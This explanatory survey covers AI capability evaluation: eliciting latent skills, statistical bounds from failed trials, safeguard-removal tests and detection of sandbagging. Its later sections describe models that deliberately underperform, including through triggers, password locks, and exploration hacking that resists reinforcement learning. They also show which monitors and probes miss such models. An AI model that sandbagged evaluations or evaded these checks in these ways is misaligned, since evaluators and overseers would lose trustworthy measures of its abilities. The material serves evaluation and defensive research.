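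Evaluators therefore need to know how often checkpoint A succeeded before the later training, what reward the developer used and how long the training lasted. A general rule about what reinforcement learning does isn't enough. A long run with step-by-step rewards on a task that A never solved quite likely created the skill. If A already succeeded once in 50 attempts, the training probably made an existing skill more reliable.

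### Abilities that appear before prompts can reach them

Repeated sampling can also miss an ability, because every attempt uses the same kind of prompt. In their influential hypothesis of hidden capabilities, Park and colleagues proposed that a generative model may acquire a capability suddenly during training, well before ordinary prompts can bring it out.

The image generators had to produce small blue circles without having seen any in training. The researchers trained them on 2,048 images of each of the other three kinds of circle and repeated the training five times. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did.

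The researchers then tested the saved checkpoints with two other methods. One added or subtracted the components for particular concepts in the model's internal representations. The other exaggerated the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than the one wanted. Both methods worked from about step 6,000 in all five runs, and neither worked before then. This suggests that the model acquired the capability at around that time and that the researchers hadn't merely found more forceful prompts.

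In another experiment, the researchers inserted the part of the final model that processes prompts into earlier checkpoints. These then produced small blue circles from about the same training step as with the other methods. The model seems to have spent the later training mainly learning to connect the prompt to something it could already draw.

Park and colleagues found a wider gap with photographs of celebrities. A model trained without photographs of women in hats failed to produce them from ordinary prompts throughout 2 million training steps, but altering its internal representations made it produce them from around step 500,000.

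The evidence for language models is less direct. The reinforcement-learning studies above mostly compare a model before and after training. They don't apply several elicitation methods to a series of pretraining checkpoints to find when a skill first became available. Du and colleagues come closest. They studied 13 checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run and used an internal intervention to raise the starting model's strict score to the final model's, but the intervention mostly brought out the required answer format.

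They had much less success with arithmetic itself. Removing a set of arithmetic features from the trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, so the model relied on them. But setting those features to a high level in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added. The starting model may have lacked the skill, or the intervention may have been too crude to bring it out. An experiment like Park and colleagues' is possible with language models, since projects such as OLMo publish many closely spaced checkpoints. But Park and colleagues' result with images is not yet a reason to assume that a given base model has hidden skills.

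### Controls for fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint

Fine-tuning A directly is often the most practical way to elicit its abilities. But the fine-tuning may itself teach the skill, so evaluators need comparisons that separate eliciting a skill from teaching it.

A stricter control than the random network described earlier is to fine-tune a weaker model or a still earlier checkpoint in the same way. If that model improves just as much, the examples are probably teaching the skill. If only A improves, A had something the other model lacked, which could be the skill itself or background knowledge that made the skill easier to learn.

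A dose-response curve shows how performance changes with the number of training examples. A jump after 20 examples suggests the ability already existed, because 20 examples contain little information about a complex skill. The number of examples needed before performance rises is more informative than the shape of the curve. Sun and colleagues' model also improved suddenly, but only after hundreds of thousands of attempts. Wang and colleagues' five-step calculation shows how steady progress on individual steps can look like a sudden gain on the whole task.

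Testing a model on held-out tasks, which share only the skill with the fine-tuning examples, helps rule out memorization. Fine-tuning may still have taught the model the skill, because a newly learned skill can also transfer to new tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, introducing complications such as gravity or a moving box separately. The model then solved 60–70% of problems with some new combinations of these complications, up from almost none before training.

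Fine-tuning on unrelated data tests whether A merely needed to learn how to take a test. The unrelated examples should match the skill-related ones in format, length and number but contain nothing about the skill. If A improves after learning to answer questions about cooking, the improvement can't come from new knowledge of pathogens. In a similar comparison, Sun and colleagues trained their model on one of two other puzzle families of similar difficulty before training it on the target puzzles. A family that also involved recognizing patterns led to near mastery of the target puzzles, while one that involved comparing numbers did not, so general practice was not enough.

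An experiment by Yue and colleagues supports the earlier warning about fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. They found that a small model trained on worked solutions from a much stronger one had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they measured. They conclude that the small model had learned new patterns of reasoning from the stronger one. Fine-tuning A on B's answers could likewise teach A the skill, since B may have learned it during post-training.

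### Testing checkpoint A

The evaluators would start by sampling A 64 times on each of the 100 tasks, with worked examples in the prompt to show the format. If A solved 60 tasks at least once, they would have good evidence that it had some of the skill, provided they could rule out lucky guesses. If it solved two, they would move on to fine-tuning.

They could use a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through pretraining, A₀, for comparison. The invented scores below show two clear outcomes on held-out tasks after fine-tuning on 50, 500 and 5,000 examples.

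| Checkpoint and training data | If A already had most of the skill | If the fine-tuning taught it |
|---|---|---|
| A, examples of the skill | 24%, 30%, 33% | 2%, 9%, 31% |
| A, unrelated examples | 21%, 22%, 22% | 2%, 3%, 3% |
| A₀, examples of the skill | 1%, 4%, 15% | 1%, 7%, 28% |

In the first outcome, training on 50 unrelated examples raises A's score from 2% to 21%. These examples contain nothing about the skill, so A must already have been able to do about a fifth of the tasks and only needed to learn how to respond. The relevant examples add a further 3 to 11 points, which could come from either elicitation or teaching.

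In the second outcome, unrelated examples hardly help, and A needs thousands of relevant ones to approach B's score. A₀ does almost as well with the same data, so the result mostly reflects the data. B's 35% is therefore very little evidence of what A could do on a small budget.

The result would be hardest to interpret if A reached 24% after 50 relevant examples but didn't improve with unrelated ones, and A₀ stayed near zero. A may have already had the skill but needed relevant examples to show it, or it may have known enough about neighbouring subjects to learn the skill very quickly. The evaluators could try other relevant examples or look for the skill in A's internal activity. If they still can't tell which explanation is right, they should report that A reached 24% after 50 relevant examples.

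## What a test can and cannot show about a checkpoint

If checkpoint A reaches 24% after 50 training examples, its evaluators know that it can do at least that well with that many examples, but not whether it could do better. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this is true of capability tests in general. A success sets a lower bound on ability, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because a different prompt, better tools or further training might have turned it into a success.

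### What a success establishes

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that a checkpoint of the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

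Those three successes settle whether the checkpoint could do it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. With ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. (The method behind such an interval captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments.)

The lower bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI's network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that the checkpoint could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network, and leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

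A post on the forum LessWrong, *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, argues that tests have the opposite asymmetry, in that a model that fails is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The two views are compatible because Barnett and Thiergart are discussing the ability that a test measures, while the post is discussing the danger that the test is a proxy for. Passing an easy biology exam shows that a model can answer easy biology questions, but making a weapon takes far more than that. If the model fails an exam on material that any weapon-maker would need, that is some evidence that it couldn't help much, provided it failed for lack of ability.

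### The premises behind a claim of absence

Suppose a developer argues that checkpoint A couldn't have helped anyone carry out a real attack, because it scored only 2%. The argument needs four premises:

1. The tasks represent the danger.
2. The evaluators' elicitation was adequate.
3. The model tried.
4. The sample was large enough.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses the first two at length and treats a model's failure to try as one way elicitation can fall short. Sample size is a statistical matter.

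Evaluators can rarely test a danger directly. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, they can't watch an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps somebody pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. Failure on this kind of test is evidence against the danger only if the real task requires the skill being tested. Barnett and Thiergart object that there may be another route to the same harm, or a harm the evaluators never thought of. They think the assumption can be defended for human misuse if the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to defend it for a model acting by itself, since the model might find a route that no human would notice.

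AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", represents a site with operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. The April checkpoint couldn't complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The best-known objection to the elicitation premise comes from CyberSecEval 2, a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a set of memory-related software flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work. According to Barnett and Thiergart, its success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, so treating the original 5% as a ceiling would have been wrong by a factor of 20. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators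 have no principled way to tell when they have reached a model's best performance. One practical sign that they have not is that the model is still making progress when an attempt reaches its limit. This happened in AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, which had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected a larger allowance to improve the model's score.

A stated elicitation budget makes this premise easier to defend, because the evaluators only have to search well among the procedures the budget allows, not consider every possible one. Another defence is to show that the model falls far short of the danger. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires developers to show this because it is hard to rule out every later improvement in scaffolding, even for GPT-2, an early and weak language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Bowen and colleagues similarly reply to Barnett and Thiergart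 that policymakers should read test results as lower bounds and leave a safety margin above them.

The necessary margin depends on the gains that better elicitation has produced elsewhere. Even a gain like Naptime's may not make a checkpoint dangerous if it can't complete the first step of a 32-step attack, but a modest improvement could if it already completes 22 steps on average. Barnett and Thiergart's objection therefore matters most for models near a threshold, which are also the models people argue about.

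Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model tried, and a model that refuses or sandbags hasn't tried. Some researchers propose training the model to perform well on the task, which should override any unwillingness. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known software flaws, where humans can supply good examples, but doubt that it would work for an attack no human has discovered, because there would be no examples to train on.

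### No successes in n attempts

The remaining premise is a matter of calculation. As in the formula for pass@k, n independent attempts with success rate p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. After seeing n failures, an evaluator can reject, at the 95% level, every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The upper bound is the value at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

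This gives an upper bound of about 14% for 20 attempts, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on interpreting a count of zero. A similar calculation works for a few successes. Checkpoint A solved 2 of 100 tasks, so the upper bound on its success rate is about 6% under the conditions of that test.

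A model that fails all 300 attempts in a test could still have a success rate close to the 1% bound. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts and could recognize a success would have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns the calculation into a formal test. Evaluators choose a threshold p₀, the success rate at which the capability would matter for policy. They assume that the model's true rate is at least p₀, and declare the capability absent only if the results are too poor to fit that assumption. The paper applies its methods to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

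The design of such a test also affects how often harmless models pass. With p₀ at 1% and no successes allowed, evaluators need about 300 attempts to limit the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold to 5%. A model whose true rate is only 0.1% would still succeed at least once, and so fail the test, about a quarter of the time. If evaluators instead make 473 attempts and allow one success, the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold is also 5%, but the 0.1% model passes about 92% of the time.

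Evaluators can also save effort by checking the results as they come in. They can't repeat the ordinary test after every attempt, because each repetition adds another chance of a false result. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead use a sequential probability ratio test, which compares how likely the results so far are at two different success rates and stops when the ratio is extreme enough. It gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

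If evaluators test ten dangerous capabilities and accept a 5% risk of error on each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one can be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, the model must then fail about 530 attempts in a row on each test, instead of 300, to be cleared.

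*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. This seems to be the opposite of the advice given here because the paper concerns studies of how much a model helps people do harm, which usually start from the assumption that it makes no difference. A correction makes the starting assumption harder to reject, so in those studies it makes a harmful effect easier to miss. When a test starts from the assumption that the capability is present, a correction instead reduces the chance of wrongly ruling it out.

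### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes independent attempts, but attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose evaluators choose 20 tasks at random from a large collection and make 15 attempts at each, and all 300 attempts fail. If the claim is about the share of tasks in the collection that the checkpoint could ever solve, the sample size is 20, and the bound is about 14% rather than the 1% that 300 independent attempts would give. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would not lower this bound.

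The formula also assumes that the grader recognizes every success. If the grader misses half of them, 300 recorded failures support a bound of about 2% on the real success rate, twice the formula's figure.

The value of p doesn't depend on the weights alone. Kaur stresses that the rate an evaluator observes also depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat being modelled and how the evaluator chose the test items. Three hundred failures with a clumsy prompt give a precise measurement of the checkpoint with that prompt, and more attempts would tighten the bound but wouldn't improve the prompt. Even with a very narrow confidence interval, GPT-4 Turbo's 5% would have been a poor guide to the 71% that the model achieved with a better scaffold.

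Even a representative sample supports only a claim about the average. A finite test can establish, to any desired accuracy, a model's expected performance on tasks drawn at random from a known source, without assumptions about how the model works. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) distinguishes this from a claim about every task in a large family, such as the claim that a model always adds correctly. The paper proves that tests of the model's answers can't generally establish the second kind of claim, because all the model's errors could be in the part of the family that nobody tested.

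The same reasoning applies to a model that nearly always fails. Suppose there are about a million possible tasks and the checkpoint can do 100 of them. Its average success rate is 0.01%, so evaluators who choose tasks at random should expect about one success in 10,000 attempts. But an attacker might know which 100 tasks to try. To rule out a case like this, evaluators need some reason to think the tasks are similar enough that failure on some implies failure on the rest.

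Wu and colleagues also study claims that cover several settings at once, such as different languages or kinds of computer network. In the worst case, accurate estimates for m unrelated settings require at least about m times as many tests as an estimate for one. Fewer tests are needed if the settings overlap enough that the same test items give information about many of them.

### Comparing two checkpoints

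In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the checkpoints were equally able, all 167,960 ways of placing the 9 successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely. The earlier checkpoint has three successes or fewer in 31,060 of them, so the probability of such a result is about 0.185. An equally large gap in favour of the earlier checkpoint would have been just as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, about 0.37. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established. With three successes for the earlier checkpoint, the newer one would have needed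 nine to meet that threshold.

The non-significant result doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally good. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns against reading such a result as evidence of safety and recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can exclude every difference large enough to matter. These data can't, because an approximate 95% interval for the change runs from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better.

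More attempts would help. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 50 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about 75 for the 95% chance that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends when missing a danger would have serious consequences. This would be expensive, since each run can use up to 100 million tokens. Comparing the number of steps completed in every run would be a cheaper improvement, because a run that fails at step 31 is better evidence of skill than one that fails at step 3.

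The Cooling Tower results also suggest that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had failed to complete it. Even if the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for that comparison alone would be about 0.21, but both results favor the newer checkpoint. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do, which is plausible, though these completion counts don't prove it. The three completions do show, without any comparison, that the newer checkpoint could complete the attack.

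Comparing two models generally takes more data than setting a bound for one. Kaur calculated that eight safety test suites would each have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting a drop in a model's rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts and a 23% chance of detecting the drop. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Yet if a model gave no harmful responses to the 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses would be about 0.6%, subject to all the conditions above. The same suite can therefore support a useful claim about one checkpoint even if it is nearly useless for ranking that checkpoint against the next.

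### What people could elicit and what a model might do by itself

Whether elicitation was adequate depends partly on its purpose. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get from a model by prompting it, modifying it or giving it tools. *Generalisation-bounding* elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might perform if something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests didn't.

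Evaluators can compare their own skills and resources with those of human adversaries. Redwood imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors who try to misuse a model. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might attempt the same thing, and are probably more skilled, so a task they fail at is reasonable evidence that those terrorists couldn't do it either. But the contractors wouldn't match everyone who experiments with openly published weights. Redwood suggests repeating the tests as methods improve, which works only while the company controls the weights. The company can retest its archived copy of checkpoint B next year and withdraw B from use if the score rises, but it can't withdraw a stolen copy.

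Evaluators cannot compare skills to assess the model's own behaviour. They have to replace the model with a version that behaves at least as dangerously as the original might in use, and Redwood discusses two ways to make one.

The easier method is to prompt a helpful-only model, since the same model can be used for many tests. The evaluators first need to list reasons why the model might underperform. Besides sandbagging, Redwood suggests a leftover aversion to harm and a habit of imitating humans, which could lead a model to answer as a person would instead of using its own best method. The evaluators then have to argue that helpful-only training removes these problems. It probably removes a general aversion to harm, because the aversion would also show up during that training and the developer could train it away. But a model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tasks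 might never do so during the training, so the evaluators would need separate evidence that such selective underperformance is unlikely.

Task-specific fine-tuning is more direct. The evaluators train the model on some examples of the dangerous skill and test it on others. This discourages underperformance on that skill, but only if the model would also underperform on the training examples. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If colluding with another model is one of the test tasks and the model does badly on it, the model might have been underperforming on that task alone. Making the training and test tasks more alike reduces this risk, but the training may then teach the skill it was meant to reveal, which is the problem described in the previous section.

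Fine-tuning can also fail without any deception. Good demonstrations are expensive, and a few may not be enough. Human demonstrators may teach the model a method that suits humans better than models. Redwood mentions RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model trained to copy the humans might score lower than one left to use its own approach.

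Neither method replaces the other. It makes sense to start with a helpful-only version, then fine-tune on the specific skill if the score is close to a threshold or the model shows signs of selective underperformance. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies mostly skipped the fine-tuning. When he wrote the post, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions fine-tuned for specific tasks, and he found limited public evidence that it was doing so.

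### Before and after mitigation

A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a model without its safety measures, usually a helpful-only version. A post-mitigation evaluation tests the model with its refusals and filters in place. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report both, because either result alone can mislead. A post-mitigation score can miss skills that checkpoint C has but refuses to use, while a helpful-only score doesn't show whether ordinary users of the public website could access those skills. Both results are lower bounds, because better elicitation might raise the helpful-only score and undiscovered jailbreaks might raise the post-mitigation score.

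Bowen and colleagues argue that weak refusals of dangerous requests are a warning even when a model has no dangerous abilities, because the next model may have such abilities and the same safety training. Some developers regard one result as enough, and might say that refusals hardly matter if a model has no dangerous abilities.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested five models from Meta's openly published Llama-3 family, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. They removed the safeguards by light fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. With the safeguards removed, compliance reached as much as 95%. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test of related knowledge hardly changed, ranging from about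 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. The original safety training had mostly made the models less willing to answer and left their knowledge in place.

To estimate how dangerous a model is in practice, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied its accuracy by its compliance rate. Most of the original models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. Without safeguards, larger models scored higher, so the gap between the original models and those without safeguards widened with scale. Tests of the original models alone would not have shown this trend.

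The product is a rough measure. The knowledge questions offer four choices, so a model that knew nothing but answered every dangerous request would score about 0.25 by guessing. The questions are also harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering dangerous ones, in which case their measure overstates the danger.

Removing safeguards can also lower a model's performance. After fine-tuning, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while editing the weights had little effect on quality. This loss didn't show up on the multiple-choice test. An evaluator who fine-tunes C to remove its refusals should therefore check its performance on harmless tasks before and after. If it fell, a low score on the dangerous tasks may be partly due to the fine-tuning.

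## Deliberate underperformance by the model or its developer

A low score is evidence that a checkpoint lacks an ability only if the model tried, and sandbagging violates that assumption without leaving a refusal in the record. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during an evaluation, whether the model or its developer causes it, and excludes accidental underperformance.

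Under-elicitation unintentionally produces the same low score as sandbagging, because the evaluators chose a poor prompt or the wrong tools. A refusal is deliberate, but evaluators can see it and count it. If the model lacks the skill, no procedure within the elicitation budget will raise its score much. Some behavior falls between refusal and sandbagging. For example, a model may give a wrong answer to a question about pathogens because it treats the right answer as too dangerous to share. The reason is the same as for a refusal, but the evaluators see only a mistake.

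Evaluators often don't know a model's true ability, so they can't measure how far its score falls short. The sandbagging test in *Propensities Please* (2026) counts an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second model, after reading the whole transcript, finds that the first model gave the wrong answer deliberately. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but it will miss a model that never states its intention.

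### Telling the model's choice from the developer's training

A model that chooses to underperform has to learn or guess what a high score would lead to, and then act on that. Its written reasoning may show this. Evaluators can also ask the same questions twice, changing only the stated consequence of doing well. If the model is less accurate when a good score would lead to retraining than when it wouldn't, lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

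A developer might hide a model's abilities from auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. The model can underperform automatically. Its reasoning then contains no plan to do so, and changing the stated consequences of the test may have no effect. The best evidence would come from the developer, such as training examples that pair easy questions with poor answers, or a score that drops sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints just as those examples enter the training data. Outsiders would need access to inspect that data.

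Developers can also cause hidden underperformance by mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A developer may try to remove a dangerous skill but only suppress it, or may train a model to stop refusing tasks explicitly and end up with one that underperforms without showing it. Neither example fits Tice and colleagues' definition well, because nobody meant to mislead an evaluator, but the score is just as misleading.

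Asking a model whether it is sandbagging doesn't help much, because a confession is weak evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models and to models with known sandbagging behavior. Among the ordinary models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B falsely confirmed 3 of the 11, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B 6.

Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss can use a multiple-choice test. A patient who doesn't know the answers will score near chance, so one who scores well below chance must know the answers and be avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, a guesser gets 17 or fewer right only about 4% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favored particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, and this can leave a score near chance.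 The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), tests for this position preference directly, but warns that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate an honest pattern of answers as well as an honest score. A score far below chance would still be strong evidence of sandbagging, but a score at chance doesn't rule it out.

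### Early experiments with hidden skills

To test a detection method, researchers need models that they know have hidden skills, such as the password-locked models described earlier. Each of these models imitated a much weaker one unless given the password, and Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the hidden skill without it.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one subject also often restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

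The method was less reliable without good demonstrations. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, it improved but often stayed far below its real ability, however many answers they used. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation that fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When they could only grade the model's own attempts, reinforcement learning recovered most of its programming skill. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it produced hardly any correct solutions to reinforce.

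The researchers locked most of these models by fine-tuning, which may instill the behavior less deeply than a whole training run would. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. Greenblatt and colleagues also say they did not model a developer who tries to defeat the auditors' fine-tuning.

Tice and colleagues proposed a method that needs no demonstrations. They add random noise to the weights, increase it in small steps and retest the model at each step. If a model is already doing its best, noise should only lower its score. In a sandbagging model, noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the skill, so the score rises for a while. They divided the best score under noise by the score without noise. Across their models and tests, the average ratio was never above 1.15 for ordinary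 models and ranged from 1.18 to more than 10 for models instructed to underperform.

The gap between 1.15 and 1.18 is narrow, so the method is convincing mainly when the improvement is large. It also depends on the noise disrupting the underperformance more than the skill. The researchers expect a weaker effect on harder tasks, where the skill may be more fragile.

### The auditing game

The AI Security Institute then tested detection methods against opponents who were trying to defeat them. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A blue team of the same size had to identify those models and the tests on which they underperformed. In a trial game with easy models, the blue team had 40 person-hours. The team caught one of the two models that were underperforming on purpose, moderately suspected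 the other, and didn't accuse any model that wasn't.

The final game used harder models. The red team trained the two sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model unless a trigger was present, and gave two of the three honest models odd habits that might look suspicious. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, tic-tac-toe and simulated hacking. The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase without training the models, and another 80 for a second phase in which training was allowed. It gave each model an overall probability of sandbagging.

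| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |

In the first phase, the blue team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. It classified one of the five models correctly in that phase and two in the second. The rules may have inflated these probabilities, since to win the blue team had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every honest model no more than 50%. With only five models, coin tosses would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the result doesn't measure the blue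 team's error rate. It is more useful for showing how each method failed.

Taylor and colleagues examined ten methods, including three that they tried only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, but many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's |
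| Having the model write the user's messages | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than honest models |
| Deception probes | Pointed to Cedar, but reacted to double negatives too |
| Sandbagging probes (after the game) | Detected Cedar on some tests and missed Oak |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Small and inconsistent improvements |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Found suspicious features, but also one in an ordinary model |
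| Training on one example from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers |
| Training on an example from another test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement, and most scores fell |

The probes in the table are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They were probably the best method in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. Adding noise worked much less well than in Tice and colleagues' experiments. It multiplied scores by 1.09 on average when the two models were sandbagging, compared with 1.04 when the trigger had unlocked the models.

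The false alarms came partly from expectations. Yew was a copy of the blue team's small comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test as suspicious, because a score so close to half might be an attempt to look neither weak nor strong.

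Training on one example recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance on each test where the blue team tried it. The team took a correct solution that a stronger model had written, trained Cedar on it many times and kept the version with the best score. The researchers later found that the method would also have worked on Oak, but the blue team ran out of time before it could train a model on the hacking test.

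Honest models improved too. A single example raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 percentage points, so the blue team continued to suspect it of holding back. The small comparison model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. The size of an improvement also didn't reliably show how much a model had been holding back. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking test after training, but only 13 when the red team supplied its trigger. Some of the difference may be due to ordinary under-elicitation or new learning.

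Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus more on removing any underperformance than on proving it was there. That is good advice for someone who only wants to know what a checkpoint can do. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* gives three reasons why detection still matters: a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways, outside testers often can't train the models they test, and nobody may be able to write a perfect demonstration of an open-ended task.

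### Underperformance that survives reinforcement learning

If good demonstrations don't exist, evaluators may have to rely on reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade the model's own attempts. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model could resist this kind of training. Exploration hacking means strategically changing which actions the model tries during reinforcement learning in order to influence the result. If the model never tries the actions that would earn a high reward, training can't strengthen them. As with the factory puzzles, the model also learns nothing from the rewards when every attempt at a problem earns the same score. To evaluators, the run looks like a failed attempt to teach a skill the model lacks.

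The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on chosen tasks, then tried to restore the skills with reinforcement learning. When the task was to write efficient code for graphics chips, a version only instructed to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, while a version trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500 steps.

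On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, one version of the model tried to give wrong answers, and its accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% under reinforcement learning. A second version chose answers by a fixed rule unrelated to the question's content, and its accuracy stayed flat. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the second version's answers being so similar that training had little variation to reinforce. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the second version still resisted training better than the first when it followed its rule only 80% of the time, and its answers then varied a fair amount.

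Other versions underperformed only when something in the prompt suggested a safety test. On programming problems, one passed about 65% of the test cases in ordinary use and about 20% when the cue was present. Its score with the cue stayed low through reinforcement learning. On the biology questions, with a search tool available, a similar model improved in ordinary use during training but got worse when the cue was present, although the training rewarded accuracy in both cases. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning often restored abilities that a model had been trained to hide. The newer result shows that it can fail to do so, which makes a failed training run weaker evidence that a skill is absent.

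The countermeasures did better here than in the auditing game. A monitoring model given only the final answers and short justifications reliably distinguished the sandbaggers from smaller models that really were bad at the tasks. Adding moderate noise to the weights raised the suppressed scores for a while. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers, so it doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. It restored the programming skill in about 80 to 100 steps, even with quality-filtered demonstrations from a smaller model, and took 10 steps in the biology setting.

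Jang and colleagues call these results "encouraging but expected", because their models wrote out their plans to underperform in their reasoning. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model directly, so it had no plan to write out, and people reading its transcripts found nothing suspicious. A monitor that catches models that write out their plans may well miss a model like Cedar. Evaluators who have only graded attempts to work with can still make resistance harder by giving partial credit. The researchers found that tasks with several test cases were harder to resist than multiple-choice questions, because different attempts pass different cases and so earn different rewards.

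### Models that nobody trained to underperform

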